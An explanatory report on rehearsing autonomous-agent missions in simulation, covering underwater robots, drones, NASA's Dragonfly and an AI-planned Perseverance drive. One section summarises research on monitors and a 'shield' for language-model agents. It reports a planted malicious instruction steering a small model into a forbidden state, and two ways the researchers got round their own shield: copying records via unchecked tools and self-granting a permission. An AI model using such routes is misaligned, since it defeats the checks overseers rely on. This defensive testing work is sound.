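# Mission Rehearsal Simulation: Checking an Autonomous Agent's Programming Before Launch

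## What is a mission rehearsal simulation?

A mission rehearsal simulation runs an autonomous agent through a specific upcoming mission in a simulated world. The agent carries the same software and mission data that it will have in the real mission. The people responsible for it watch how it handles the dangers they expect, look for mistakes and gaps in its instructions, and sometimes compare different ways of doing the job. The practice suits machines that nobody can reach once they are under way, such as underwater robots and spacecraft. Engineers also use it for uncrewed aircraft and for software agents that work only on computer systems.

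An agent is the software that chooses the actions of a vehicle or computer system during a mission without step-by-step human commands. It can be a program that steers from one waypoint to the next, or a learned agent, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data or in simulation rather than from hand-written rules. Agent programming is everything that determines what the agent will do on the mission: code, trained weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), the mission script, parameters, limits and map data. The term is this broad because a wrong depth on a chart can cause the loss of a vehicle just as a bug can. Launch is the moment the agent begins to act in the real world. This means take-off for an aircraft, the uplink of commands for a spacecraft, and access to live systems for a software agent.

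A rehearsal consists of one or more scenarios. A scenario is a fully specified simulated situation: the starting state, the environment, the threats, any equipment faults, and the random seed, a number that fixes every chance event so that the run can be repeated. A threat is anything in the environment that can defeat the mission or cause harm, such as a missile battery or a tidal current.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of the real world that matter for a stated use. For example, a simulator that reproduces the seabed's appearance perfectly but leaves out currents has high fidelity for checking whether a camera will recognise a wreck, but very low fidelity for checking whether the battery will last.

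### Training, testing, proof and crew drills

Several other activities use the same simulators, and one of them uses the same name.

Engineers use a rehearsal to learn about an agent without changing it, unlike training in simulation, which changes the agent. If they alter the agent's programming afterward, they have a different agent and need to rehearse again. An agent trained in a simulator may have learned habits that work only because of that simulator's flaws, and a rehearsal in the same simulator will make those habits look like skill.

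A mission rehearsal simulation tests a single mission before launch, using that mission's route, date and data. Testing during development checks whether the software works across the missions its developers have in mind, but an autopilot that has passed years of these general tests can still be given a route that goes through a hill.

A mathematical proof establishes that a property holds in every case covered by a formal description of the agent or its orders. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have taken a similar approach to orders for robots. According to the school's slides, the aim is to check logically that human-approved orders are precise, unambiguous and free of internal contradictions. A rehearsal can show whether a current will push the robot off its track, which a logical check cannot, but only for the scenarios that somebody ran. The school's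 report *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* describes a method that uses both. Planners write the orders in a form that people and machines can read, test them for logical coherence, run them in simulation, and repeat the process until the orders are ready.

In spaceflight, "mission rehearsal" can also mean a training exercise for people. *Essentials for Team Based Rehearsals*, by Gomez-Rosa, Cifuentes and colleagues, describes how NASA prepares its flight teams. A rehearsal director picks critical events, such as an orbit insertion or the first power-up of an instrument, and writes down objectives and the evidence observers must see for each. A small group invents problems for the team to face. These exercises also reveal faults in equipment and procedures, but their main purpose is to prepare the team. The events practised include the handover between shifts, which has no counterpart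 for an agent.

Engineers distinguish between verification, which is checking that a system was built as specified, and validation, which is checking that it does what people need in the real setting. Suppose an underwater robot has orders to keep three metres above the seabed. A simulated run in which it keeps three metres helps to verify its programming. The run can help to validate that three metres is enough to clear the wreck in the harbour mouth only if the simulated harbour includes the wreck. Rehearsal can therefore do a good deal of verification with a modest simulator, but its value for validation is limited by the simulator's fidelity.

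### Robots that nobody can reach

Brutzman, a naval officer, made an early and detailed case for simulated missions in his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *NPS AUV Integrated Simulator* (1992). He started from the fact that once an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) dives, its operators cannot monitor it, diagnose a problem or override a failure. The school tested its own AUV, which was eight feet long and weighed 387 pounds, in the campus swimming pool. Many students and professors competed for time with it, and they had only limited means of checking new software beforehand. Brutzman blamed the limited checking for "several operational test failures and frustrating delays".

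Brutzman's remedy was a network that connected a graphics workstation, the developers' computers and a laboratory copy of the vehicle's computer. Before a mission, developers could test new software on the network. In what he called pseudo-mission testing, they ran the vehicle's program from start to finish, either on the laboratory copy or on the real vehicle fixed to a test bench. After a mission, the workstation replayed the telemetry, a record of position, attitude and sensor readings that the vehicle saved ten times a second. Simulated and real runs could use the same file format, so a researcher could lay a predicted track over an actual one and adjust the model until the two matched.

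The prototype ran unmodified vehicle software on the laboratory computer and saved its telemetry properly, and the workstation played the result back. But nobody had yet simulated the sonar or the response of the control surfaces, so the prototype could not show how the software would respond to an obstacle. Brutzman nevertheless called checking in an integrated simulator before a mission the only way to ensure "complete vehicle integrity". His prototype could not support that claim, and probably no simulator could, because it would have to test every possible scenario. He also described a simulator with the opposite weakness, which Draper Laboratories had built for another underwater vehicle. It had sophisticated models of water and machinery, but it imitated the vehicle's processors on a mainframe instead of using the real ones.

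Much of this was still development testing. The school's later software is a clearer example of rehearsing particular missions. *The Autonomous Unmanned Vehicle Workbench* (Davis and Brutzman, 2005) describes it as a tool for planning, rehearsing and replaying missions. It used a common mission language, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which had 26 commands for an underwater vehicle, including "go to this waypoint", "keep this depth" and "surface for a GPS fix". An operator put the commands in order and chose a vehicle. The workbench then ran the script against a physical model of that vehicle, in real time or many times faster, with other vehicles in the same simulated sea if the plan called for them. Once the operator was satisfied, the software translated the same script into the real vehicle's own format for loading.

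A weakness of this arrangement is that translation comes after rehearsal. REMUS, a commercial underwater vehicle, has navigation modes that ordinary AVCL commands cannot express. The planner records the mode in an annotation that only the REMUS translator reads. Since annotations do not directly affect how a mission runs, a wrong mode could presumably go undetected in rehearsal and only show up once the vehicle is in the water.

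The models also differed a good deal in fidelity. The underwater vehicle model computed motion in all six degrees of freedom (three directions and three rotations) from 61 force and moment coefficients and a set of figures specific to the vehicle. The aircraft model assumed standard-day atmospheric conditions. The surface boat model was a placeholder that represented only forward speed and rate of turn. It could show that a boat's waypoints were in the wrong order, but it couldn't show a boat capsizing because it didn't include roll.

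Later accounts divide use of the workbench into rehearsal, real-time control of the robot during its mission, and replay of the recorded results. Brutzman and Weekley (2009), in *Robot Mission Rehearsal and Replay using the Autonomous Unmanned Vehicle (AUV) Workbench*, taught it in that order, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Autonomous Unmanned Vehicle (AUV) Workbench* page, last revised in 2016, keeps the same three parts. Replay needs recorded data, and a flyer from the school's later project on *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* argues that no experiment, real or virtual, is repeatable without an archive of orders, telemetry and sensor records. AVCL could record what a robot was to do and what it did, but Naval Postgraduate School slides on the language list "defining unit tests and expected results" as future work. The person watching a simulated run still had to judge whether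 it was satisfactory.

### Flying it until it is correct

In the 1990s, engineers working on an American uncrewed aircraft described the idea in its simplest form. Their briefing slide *FATE Control Station Statement of Task* explains that the project, FATE, began with an experimental aircraft that was unmanned to save money, and shifted towards a combat aircraft when the Pentagon's research agency DARPA took an interest. The engineers had to define its ground control station. They produced a set of requirements rather than a station, and *FATE Control Station Conclusions* advises delaying any firm choice of station until the aircraft and its missions were clearer.

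One requirement was to simulate each mission in full, from planning to debrief. The crew would record a simulated flight, refly it until it was correct, and then have the real aircraft repeat it. The engineers compared this to a player piano.

The piano comparison suits the way the aircraft was expected to fly most of the time. In the mode that *FATE Control Station Vehicle Control/Autopilot Simulation & Ground Testing Capabilities* calls Auto Flight, a program loaded before launch directs the mission, and if all goes as planned, nobody sends the aircraft any commands. With a fixed script, the crew launches the same list of instructions it rehearsed, so one correct run is decent evidence that the list is right. But the comparison slightly understates how much conditions vary, because an aircraft meets new weather on each flight while a piano hammer always hits the same string. An AVCL waypoint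 command stays in force until the vehicle arrives, so the timing of every later command depends on the current.

An agent that chooses its own actions fits the scheme much less well. Davis and Brutzman give a small example in a second form of AVCL, one that states goals instead of an ordered list of commands. The vehicle searches area A. If the search succeeds it takes a sample there and then searches area B; if the search fails it goes straight to area B. Either way it finishes by meeting another vehicle. Each goal can succeed or fail, and counting the branches gives nine different courses that this four-goal mission can take. A single simulated run follows one of them. Within each goal the agent also has to find its own track, which the file does not contain. (In 2005 the workbench could not yet rehearse missions of this kind.)

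Rehearsing such a mission in simulation until one run is correct proves rather little, because the vehicle will carry the agent that made the choices, not a recording of that run, and the agent may choose differently in a different sea. To learn how it behaves, people have to vary the scenario and examine many runs. This already applies in part to NASA's Mars rover Perseverance, which picks some of its own path on a drive. It applies even more to the learned agents that have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, because their rules aren't written out for anyone to read.

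The four-goal mission also shows how programming can go wrong. An error of commission is programming that is present but wrong. For example, the centre of area A lies in the Pacific at 121.75 degrees west, which the file gives as a negative number. Without the minus sign, the file would direct the vehicle to search the mouth of the Yangtze.

An error of omission is missing programming, such as the lack of a rule for a situation that the agent meets. In the example file, the sampling goal has a next step for success but none for failure. If the sampler jams, the mission ends and the vehicle goes home without searching area B or meeting its partner. Davis and Brutzman present this behavior as how the language works, and a planner might want it. But a planner who had never thought about a jammed sampler would have written the same file. AVCL has a schema, a formal definition of what a valid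 mission file may contain, which lets software catch malformed files automatically. It can't detect this omission because the file is valid. A rehearsal would expose the gap if somebody thought to make the sampler fail.

This is why omissions are the harder kind. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* states as its precept that well-structured orders can give commanders confidence that a system will do what it is told and not do what it is forbidden. Omissions concern the cases the orders don't cover.

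### A plan for an autonomous aircraft

On 10 September 2026 the US Navy tested Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP), software that does for aircraft roughly what AVCL did for underwater robots. Ryan reports in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) that human planners set out each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations in the Navy's existing planning system. CAMP then translated the plan into instructions for an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that stood in for future autonomous aircraft. The Navy intends CAMP to work across different aircraft, so that planners need not rewrite a plan for each type.

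Accounts of the trial differ on how much the aircraft decided for itself. In *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, Ceder (2026) describes Navy staff watching the aircraft carry out a plan that specified what to do and when. The manufacturer, General Atomics, claims in a press release published by Seapower as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026) that the autonomy software reasoned over the plan and adapted it in real time as the scenario changed, though a company's description of its own product deserves some caution. A rehearsal would have to check a fixed plan if Ceder's account is right, but an agent that changes its plan during flight if General Atomics is right.

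In April GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics company that makes the Avenger, said the settings planners would configure include the aircraft's behavioural tasks, its rules of engagement (the conditions under which it may use force) and the thresholds for its AI decisions. These are all important parts of the agent's programming. A threshold that is slightly too low is an error of commission, and rules of engagement that don't cover an airliner straying into the area contain an error of omission. The company planned to connect the project to the Navy's simulation environments for testing. The September trial used a live, virtual and constructive set-up, which mixes real vehicles, simulators with people at the controls and computer-generated participants. According to the press release, this supports mission rehearsal at scale. CAMP's translation step can introduce errors of its own, so the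 rehearsal should use the translated version that the aircraft will carry.

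## How does a rehearsal run, and what counts as passing?

A rehearsal begins when the team freezes one version of everything in the agent programming, including the edition of the chart. The team stores a checksum for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Shortly before launch, the team computes the checksums again on the vehicle. If they match, the vehicle is carrying what the team rehearsed. An agent built on a language model is harder to freeze because the supplier may replace the model. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, point out that armed forces will buy such models as components, which vendors update on their own schedule.

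The remaining steps use an invented mission in which an underwater survey vehicle has to map the floor of a harbour channel with sonar and return to the pier. It follows six parallel lanes, each 3 km long, at 1.5 metres per second, which takes about three hours and twenty minutes plus the turns and the trip out and back. Ferries pass overhead, and fishing nets hang along the eastern side. At one bend, the ebb tide runs partly across the channel and pushes the vehicle towards the nets. GPS doesn't work under water, so the vehicle fixes its position from acoustic beacons on the seabed. If the fixes stop, it estimates its position from its heading and its speed through the water. After ten minutes without a fix, it surfaces to use GPS.

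### From scenario to trace

The engineers load a scenario that specifies an ebb tide on the planned date, a full battery, the ferry timetable, a beacon receiver that fails after three hours and ten minutes, and a random seed. The simulator then advances the mission in small steps of perhaps a tenth of a second, each with four parts.

1. The simulator computes the world, including the position of every ferry and the strength of the tide.
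2. It works out what each sensor would report in that world, with realistic noise and errors.
3. The agent receives the readings and chooses an action, such as five degrees of rudder.
4. The vehicle model turns the action into forces and motion, which gives the vehicle's new position for the next step.

The agent gets only the sensor readings, so its estimate of its own position can be wrong, as it can in a real harbour. The simulator keeps the true position separately.

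Engineers inject a threat by changing the simulated world, for example by sending a ferry off its timetable. They inject a fault by changing a sensor reading or the way the vehicle responds to a command. Different faults in the same sensor can have different effects, so rehearsing one doesn't test the others. If the beacon receiver falls silent, the agent's ten-minute timer starts, but if the receiver keeps repeating its last reading, the timer never starts and the vehicle may never surface.

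During the run, the simulator records a trace, which is a time-stamped list of true positions, sensor readings, the agent's estimates and commands, and every injected event. Afterwards, a program checks the trace against the pass conditions. Brutzman's vehicle saved similar telemetry in the swimming pool, but a vehicle's own telemetry doesn't include its true position, which someone has to measure by tracking the vehicle from outside.

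### Clocks, seeds and delays

When a run fails, engineers change something and run the scenario again. Unless everything else stays the same, they can't tell whether the change fixed the fault or the ferry merely passed a minute later. Reusing the random seed repeats chance events such as sonar noise. It helps to give each source of chance its own seed, because otherwise adding a ferry to the scenario uses up some of the random numbers and changes the noise in every later sonar reading.

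A subtler problem arises when the agent and the simulator use different clocks. Suppose the simulator runs the survey at twenty times real speed, but the agent's ten-minute timer for surfacing runs on the computer's own clock. The timer then runs out after two hundred simulated minutes, so the vehicle in effect never surfaces. To prevent this, the agent has to use the simulator's clock.

The agent's computing time also matters. Many simulators pause the simulated world until the agent responds, which makes runs repeatable but gives the agent unlimited time. If the real computer takes two seconds to process a sonar image, the real vehicle covers three metres before it reacts, and the simulation leaves out that movement.

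Most agents consist of several programs that send each other messages, and on an ordinary computer the order of two nearly simultaneous messages can vary between runs. The steering program may read the position just before a new fix arrives in one run and just after it in the next, and the two tracks will then diverge even with the same seed. Engineers therefore specify the message delays in the scenario. Setting every delay to zero would also make runs repeatable, but it would hide any fault that only a late message triggers. If the agent uses a language model on a vendor's servers, the team may not be able to make runs repeatable, since the same input can produce different answers, but it can at least record each answer to replay the run.

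### Ordinary computers or the vehicle's own

Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the agent's real software on ordinary computers. A five-hour survey takes fifteen minutes at twenty times real speed, and a team can run many scenarios side by side. This is enough to find wrong waypoints, badly chosen limits, missing rules and faulty logic.

In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the software runs on the vehicle's own computers, and the simulator feeds them signals in place of the real sensors. The simulation normally has to run in real time because the devices work at only one speed, so the five-hour survey takes five hours. But it can expose problems that might never occur on a laptop with a faster processor and a bigger disk, such as a processor that falls behind when sonar processing and data logging coincide, a driver that drops part of a message, or a disk that fills up in the fourth hour.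 Brutzman's laboratory copy of the vehicle's computer was an early step toward this method.

The hardware version can require a lot of equipment, as it does for NASA's Dragonfly mission. Dragonfly is a car-sized rotorcraft that will leave for Titan, Saturn's largest moon, no earlier than July 2028 and arrive in 2034. NASA (2026) announced Dragonfly's first complete simulated flight on 23 October 2026. According to NASA, the simulated vehicle separates from its protective backshell, flies quickly over the dunes, scans for a safe landing site, turns, descends and lands.

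OKDIARIO's *Así es el primer vuelo del dron Dragonfly de la NASA*, a Spanish press report based on the announcement, describes the test. It ran in real time at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, on electronics built to match the flight vehicle's. Engineers combined the flight software with simulated data from two navigation cameras, inertial units that register rotation and acceleration, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar was the last component they needed for a full simulation.

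Witte, Jenkins and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Flight Testing of Dragonfly's Electro-Optical Terrain Sensing Function*, explain that optical measurements from the cameras feed the onboard navigation filter, the software that estimates where the vehicle is. The simulator therefore had to draw Titan quickly, so the team built a camera emulator on graphics processors that produced each scene in about 20 to 70 milliseconds, the same as the exposure times the real cameras will use. If each image had taken half a second, the navigation software would have worked from stale images and might have failed for a reason that doesn't exist on Titan.

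Zach Putnam, the lead engineer for Dragonfly's mobility system, calls the first flight the most demanding. It uses every flight sensor, and it has fewer fallback landing sites because it begins in mid-air over ground that no earlier flight has scouted. On later flights, Brinkmann reports in Aerospace America, Dragonfly will keep a running list of five nearby landing sites from earlier aerial reconnaissance and can sometimes return to where it took off.

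The team started with the spin of a single rotor and progressed through a short hop and a partial scouting flight to this run, adding sensors at each stage. According to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, the run let engineers check how each onboard system works and how the systems exchange data. The run is good evidence about a flight on which nothing breaks. Tests with deliberate faults and a repeat on the real flight hardware will come later. Launch is still almost two years away, and the software will probably change before then. Existing data on Titan's surface are too coarse for engineers to plan every move in advance, so the virtual dunes are a plausible version of Titan's terrain, not a copy of the landing site.

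### Writing the pass conditions

A landing is easy to recognise, but most missions need a more exact definition of success, and the team should write it before anyone sees a result. For the harbour survey it might write these three conditions:

- **Coverage:** by the end of the mission, the sonar has mapped at least 95 per cent of the channel floor.
- **Nets:** the vehicle never enters the net zone, a strip on the chart that contains the nets and 25 metres of water around them.
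- **Return:** within five hours of launch the vehicle reaches the pier with at least 15 per cent of its battery left.

The net condition has to refer to the vehicle's true position. If the checking program used the agent's estimate, a lost vehicle could pass while tangled in a net. A run also has to meet all the conditions to pass, because a vehicle could meet the net condition by never leaving the pier, and could meet the coverage condition even if it sank after mapping the whole channel.

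Ferries call for a condition about order: the vehicle should listen for ships before it surfaces. In ordinary English that is too vague to check, because a vehicle that listened once at the pier, three hours earlier, has listened before surfacing. Temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen, forces the team to be exact. A first attempt might be:

G (rise → P[0,60] quiet)

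G means "at every moment of the run". The arrow means "if … then". P[0,60] means "at some moment in the past 60 seconds". *Rise* is true when the agent orders the vehicle to the surface, and *quiet* is true when its underwater microphone picks up no propeller. So the agent may order the vehicle to the surface only if *quiet* was true at some moment in the past 60 seconds.

This formula has a hole. A vehicle that heard nothing 55 seconds ago and a ferry 5 seconds ago passes. The team needs H, "at every moment in the past", in place of P:

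G (rise → H[0,60] quiet)

A broken microphone also picks up no propeller noise, so the definition of *quiet* has to require a working microphone. Neither problem is obvious in the English sentence.

The same notation covers the other conditions. The net condition is G ¬net, where ¬ means "not". The return condition is F[0,5h] home, where F means "at some moment in the future" and *home* includes the battery requirement. A program can report a breach of the net condition at the time step when the vehicle crosses the line, and stop the run there. It can't report a failure to return until the five hours are up. Without a deadline, it could never report one, because the vehicle might still return later.

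### Following a failure to its cause

Suppose the survey fails the net condition 3 hours, 16 minutes and 15 seconds after launch. The trace shows that the vehicle's true position was then at the edge of the net zone. The agent's estimate was 150 metres further west, exactly on the sixth lane, so an engineer who had only the agent's own log would find nothing wrong.

The engineer goes back through the trace to find where the two positions start to differ. They agree until 3 hours and 10 minutes, when the beacon receiver stops producing readings. As programmed, the agent then estimates its position from heading and speed and starts the ten-minute timer. But the tide at the bend is pushing the vehicle east at 0.4 metres per second, and the estimate doesn't account for currents. The vehicle covers the 150 metres to the net zone in 375 seconds, or six and a quarter minutes, with almost four minutes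 left on the timer.

So the code works as written, but the ten-minute limit is wrong for this channel. Before changing it, the engineer should check the current against tidal measurements, because a simulator with an exaggerated tide would produce the same failure. If the current is right, a four-minute limit might work. The vehicle would then drift 96 metres before it starts to rise and about 30 more during the 75 seconds it needs to surface and get a GPS fix, leaving 24 metres to spare.

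The engineer runs the scenario again with the same seed. The vehicle stays clear of the nets, but now it fails the ferry condition. It surfaces in mid-channel as soon as the four minutes are up, without listening, because nobody wrote a rule that tells it to listen. The old limit had hidden this omission, since the earlier run ended at the nets before the vehicle had any reason to surface. A repair can easily uncover or create another fault, which is why the team has to repeat all the scenarios after a change and not only the one that failed. (How many it needs is a statistical question.)

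### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) checked a real plan that a language model had written. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives by the rover, on 8 and 10 December. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart, and the rover receives new instructions at each one. For these drives, Anthropic's model Claude did that work. It analysed images from Mars orbit and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

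Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes more of the procedure. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the route out of ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from an earlier generation of Mars rovers.

The freeze was simple because Claude stayed on Earth. It might have produced a different route if asked again, but the engineers only had to check one finished list of commands. On Mars, the rover's own software carried out those commands, using AutoNav to steer around obstacles between waypoints. In this report's terms, Claude wrote part of the agent programming but was not the agent.

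The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before they sent anything to Mars. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check, in which the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the way. The number of variables is little evidence of how severe the test was, because a single uneventful drive can generate a huge number of them. Neither JPL nor Anthropic gives the pass conditions or says how many scenarios the engineers ran.

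Anthropic reports that the rover drivers also made minor changes to the route, although JPL's announcement credits the AI with planning "without the input of human route planners". The drivers divided the route more finely where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because pictures from the rover's ground-level cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit in 2009. Anthropic credits this correction to the drivers' review, not to the simulation. If the digital twin built its terrain from the same orbital pictures Claude used, it could hardly have shown the ripples more clearly than those pictures did.

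Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, and the second drive took two and a half hours. Anthropic reports that the rover followed the planned path. A model had proposed the route, a simulation had checked it and experienced drivers had corrected it, so we can't tell from these drives how the route would have fared without the corrections, or how much the digital twin contributed.

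### Turning tool calls into events

A rover's trace consists largely of positions and other measurements, but a language-model agent that works on computer systems acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to plan a route or send a record. Kekatos and colleagues developed a way to test these actions against pass conditions using runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor checks behaviour against a formal specification while the system runs.

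The main example is a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations. In four calls, it requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable on its own, but the free text of the amended cargo list mentions ammunition, which an aircraft under a medical marking may not carry. To catch the violation, a monitor has to keep a record of the marking, check the text, and track the aircraft's location.

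The researchers therefore convert every call, result and observation into an event with six fields: the time, the actor, the kind of event, the tool, its arguments and a set of labels. Three monitors read the same stream of events. One checks places, one checks order and timing, and one checks the meaning of text. Each returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts are for judgements that rest on a rule of thumb. The combined verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts.

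One call can have several effects at once, such as opening a channel and moving a record. The monitor must receive these together as a single moment, because receiving them as separate moments would silently stretch every time limit in the specification.

The place monitor uses one map for the movement of both aircraft and data. Some points are landing zones and threats, with distances in kilometres between them, and others are computers, with one-way links that count each crossing into a different security domain. The same search can establish whether an aircraft would come too close to a threat and whether a casualty's record could reach a partner that has no right to it. Kekatos and colleagues keep this search separate from the timing rules because no single formula in the temporal logic they use can express "there is some route from here to there" for networks of every size. An engineer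 could list all the routes in a small fixed network, but the agent can open a new channel during a run and make the list wrong.

The simulated world also lets the system prevent violations. A component called a shield applies each proposed call to a copy of the world, gets the verdict, and undoes the call. It carries out the call in the main simulation only if the verdict allows it.

The researchers tested this on nine sequences that break the rules and nine harmless ones. With no monitor, all nine violations succeeded. With any single monitor, seven succeeded, and with the best pair, three did. With all three monitors and a policy of also refusing presumed violations, none succeeded, and the shield refused no harmless sequences. A simpler guard that checked one call at a time let six violations through and blocked three harmless sequences. A second set of tests, on military supply convoys,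 gave identical figures, but the researchers had deliberately built it to mirror the first, so it adds little independent evidence.

The researchers then generated 400 random variations for each setting, and the full system again made no mistakes in the reported results. The generator had earlier exposed a bug in which two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names. As a result, the shield refused a legitimate data feed in all 33 variations that included one. The hand-written tests had missed this because none of them granted the permission. The researchers also designed the violations against their own rules, which makes success easier. Their text monitor only checks for a list of cue words, so a paraphrase would defeat it.

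One small experiment used an actual language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers ran twelve episodes in each condition. When they planted a malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden state in six of twelve episodes without the shield and in none with it. The shield also interfered in episodes without the planted instruction, refusing an average of 4.6 calls in each, although the model could try another way.

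A larger experiment used a planner scripted to deliver casualties' records as fast as possible. It was not given the release rules. Over 400 episodes, the shield cut violations from 77 per cent to zero, while deliveries fell from 100 to 85 per cent. In the episodes that the planner abandoned, it could not reach any permitted facility, so failing the mission was the right result. If the researchers had measured only violations, a shield that blocked everything would have scored just as well.

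The researchers had to measure deliveries separately because their specification language can't require that something eventually happen. Its timing rules can refer only to the past. For instance, the rule about urgent casualties requires that when an aircraft launches, someone reported the casualty within the past hour. If no aircraft ever launches, the rule isn't broken, even though the casualty is never evacuated. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet write a condition such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility", which is the main goal of an evacuation.

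The researchers also attacked their own shield and found two ways around it. Three of the tools that could place a record somewhere bypassed the place check, so an agent could copy a record to a forbidden computer instead of sending it there. The agent could also grant itself the permission that a rule required. They fixed both problems, the second by accepting a permission only when the event's actor field names someone other than the agent. The survey vehicle's ferry condition has a similar weakness because it applies only when the agent orders an ascent. A vehicle that drops its emergency ballast and floats up under a ferry would pass.

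## Which programming errors and omissions does rehearsal catch?

Faults in an agent's programming range from a mistyped command to a rule that nobody thought to write. Some can be found without simulation. Others appear only if the simulation models the sea accurately, uses the vehicle's own computer, or includes a scenario that someone must think to test.

### What it takes to reveal a fault

Malformed and out-of-range commands are the easiest faults to find, because a static check can detect them by examining the mission files without running them. *Command Errors*, an undated note on spacecraft operations, recommends checking every command file to confirm that each command exists, has the right number and type of arguments, stays within its permitted range, and has the mission's approval for use. A range check would catch an order to dive to 300 metres in a harbour 12 metres deep, but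 only if somebody had set a sensible range. The limits themselves can be wrong. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises a study in which Wang and colleagues sorted 569 bugs in two open-source autopilots into eight categories, one of which consists of wrong limits, such as one that lets negative values through.

Finding faults of sequence and logic requires running the script in a simulator, but the simulation need not be realistic. Suppose the script for the harbour survey switches the sonar on after the last lane instead of before the first. Every command is valid, but even a simulator that treats the vehicle as a point moving across a map would expose the mistake, because the mapped area would be zero at the end of the run.

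A crude simulator isn't enough to catch faults that depend on physics or sensing. *RouthSearch* (2025) describes a drone whose position controller had bad gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to an error. The researchers ordered the drone into Brake mode, which should stop it as soon as possible. The software set a target speed of zero, but the unstable drone never reached it and kept flying in circles. A simulator that sets the speed to zero on command would have shown the drone stopping.

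Timing and interaction faults appear only when events coincide or occur in a particular order. To find them, engineers may have to vary message delays or use hardware-in-the-loop simulation.

A simulator can reveal a missing rule only if someone creates the situation that the rule should cover. This is true at any level of fidelity, and even the crudest simulator can reveal some missing rules.

### Replaying ArduPilot's old bugs

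In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) studied how many real faults can be caught with only a simple simulation. They used the history of ArduPilot, free autopilot software for copters, planes, rovers and submarines, and filtered the 29,081 changes its developers had made before October 2017 down to 333 likely bug fixes. Two researchers judged each one independently and a third person settled their disagreements, which left 228 bugs. The study excluded the submarine software because it had no simulator.

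The researchers had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation. They found the opposite:

- 10 bugs needed particular physical hardware.
- 13 needed events to happen at the same time.
- 22 depended on the environment, for example on wind or on a person to throw the plane into the air.
- 81 appeared only in a particular configuration of the software.

The groups of 10, 13 and 22 bugs can overlap, so at least 183 bugs (80 per cent) needed no special hardware, coinciding events or particular environment.

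Tests can catch two of the bugs without simulating weather or terrain. In the first, if an operator armed a copter (enabled its motors) when it was already armed, it would refuse to arm again after being disarmed. The commands arm, arm, disarm, arm expose this bug because the last one fails. In the second, a programmer had left out one statement, so an order to release the parachute also started a motor test. A test can catch this by sending the parachute order to a disarmed copter and checking that it stays disarmed.

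The 80 per cent figure covers known bugs, which are much easier to reproduce than unknown bugs are to find. The person who writes the four-command arming test, for example, already knows about the bug. The researchers labelled the bugs mainly by reading the code changes, and ran the faulty software only in some cases. Their collection also contains only bugs that developers had found and fixed, and Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and fix. The result is also dated, since it describes software written between 2010 and 2017.

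The 81 configuration bugs are hard to catch with general testing because the number of possible configurations is enormous. Mission rehearsal has an advantage because it has to cover only the configuration that the vehicle will carry.

In *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Taylor, Boubin and colleagues (2021) later examined 277 bugs that developers of ArduPilot and a rival autopilot, PX4, dealt with between 2016 and 2020. They judged 74 per cent reproducible under default settings and another 20 per cent under modified settings, while 6 per cent needed specific hardware or special timing. In their conclusion, however, they give the share reproducible in simulation as 43 per cent, without explaining the difference. Both studies suggest that simulation can reproduce a large share of known bugs, but the exact share is unsettled.

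Taylor and colleagues also found that about 21 per cent of the bugs could make the aircraft crash or fly out of control, and that mishandled sensor readings caused 39 per cent of those. In one example, a plane lost its GPS signal and the GPS then reported a speed of zero. The software classified the plane as stalled and crashed, and switched off the motors in mid-air. A simulated flight would reveal this bug only if someone made the GPS fail.

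The researchers put five such bugs back into old versions of the software and ran them in simulation with deliberate sensor failures. Two of the five also appeared when a sensor other than the one in the original bug report failed. A team that rehearses only the reported sensor failure may therefore conclude too early that it has dealt with the problem.

### Finding what nobody wrote

One of the PX4 bugs was an omission. If a drone lost GPS and its battery ran low soon afterwards, the software tried to fly home, which it couldn't do without knowing its position. The software issued a warning but had no further instruction, so the drone hovered until the battery ran out and then crashed. The developers fixed the bug by adding a rule that the drone should descend if it can't fly home.

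To reveal this omission, a scenario has to make the GPS fail and then drain the battery. The missing rule isn't needed if only the GPS fails, and the drone flies home if only the battery runs low. The rehearsal also has to require a controlled landing as a pass condition. If it only required the drone to stay out of restricted airspace, the crash would count as a pass.

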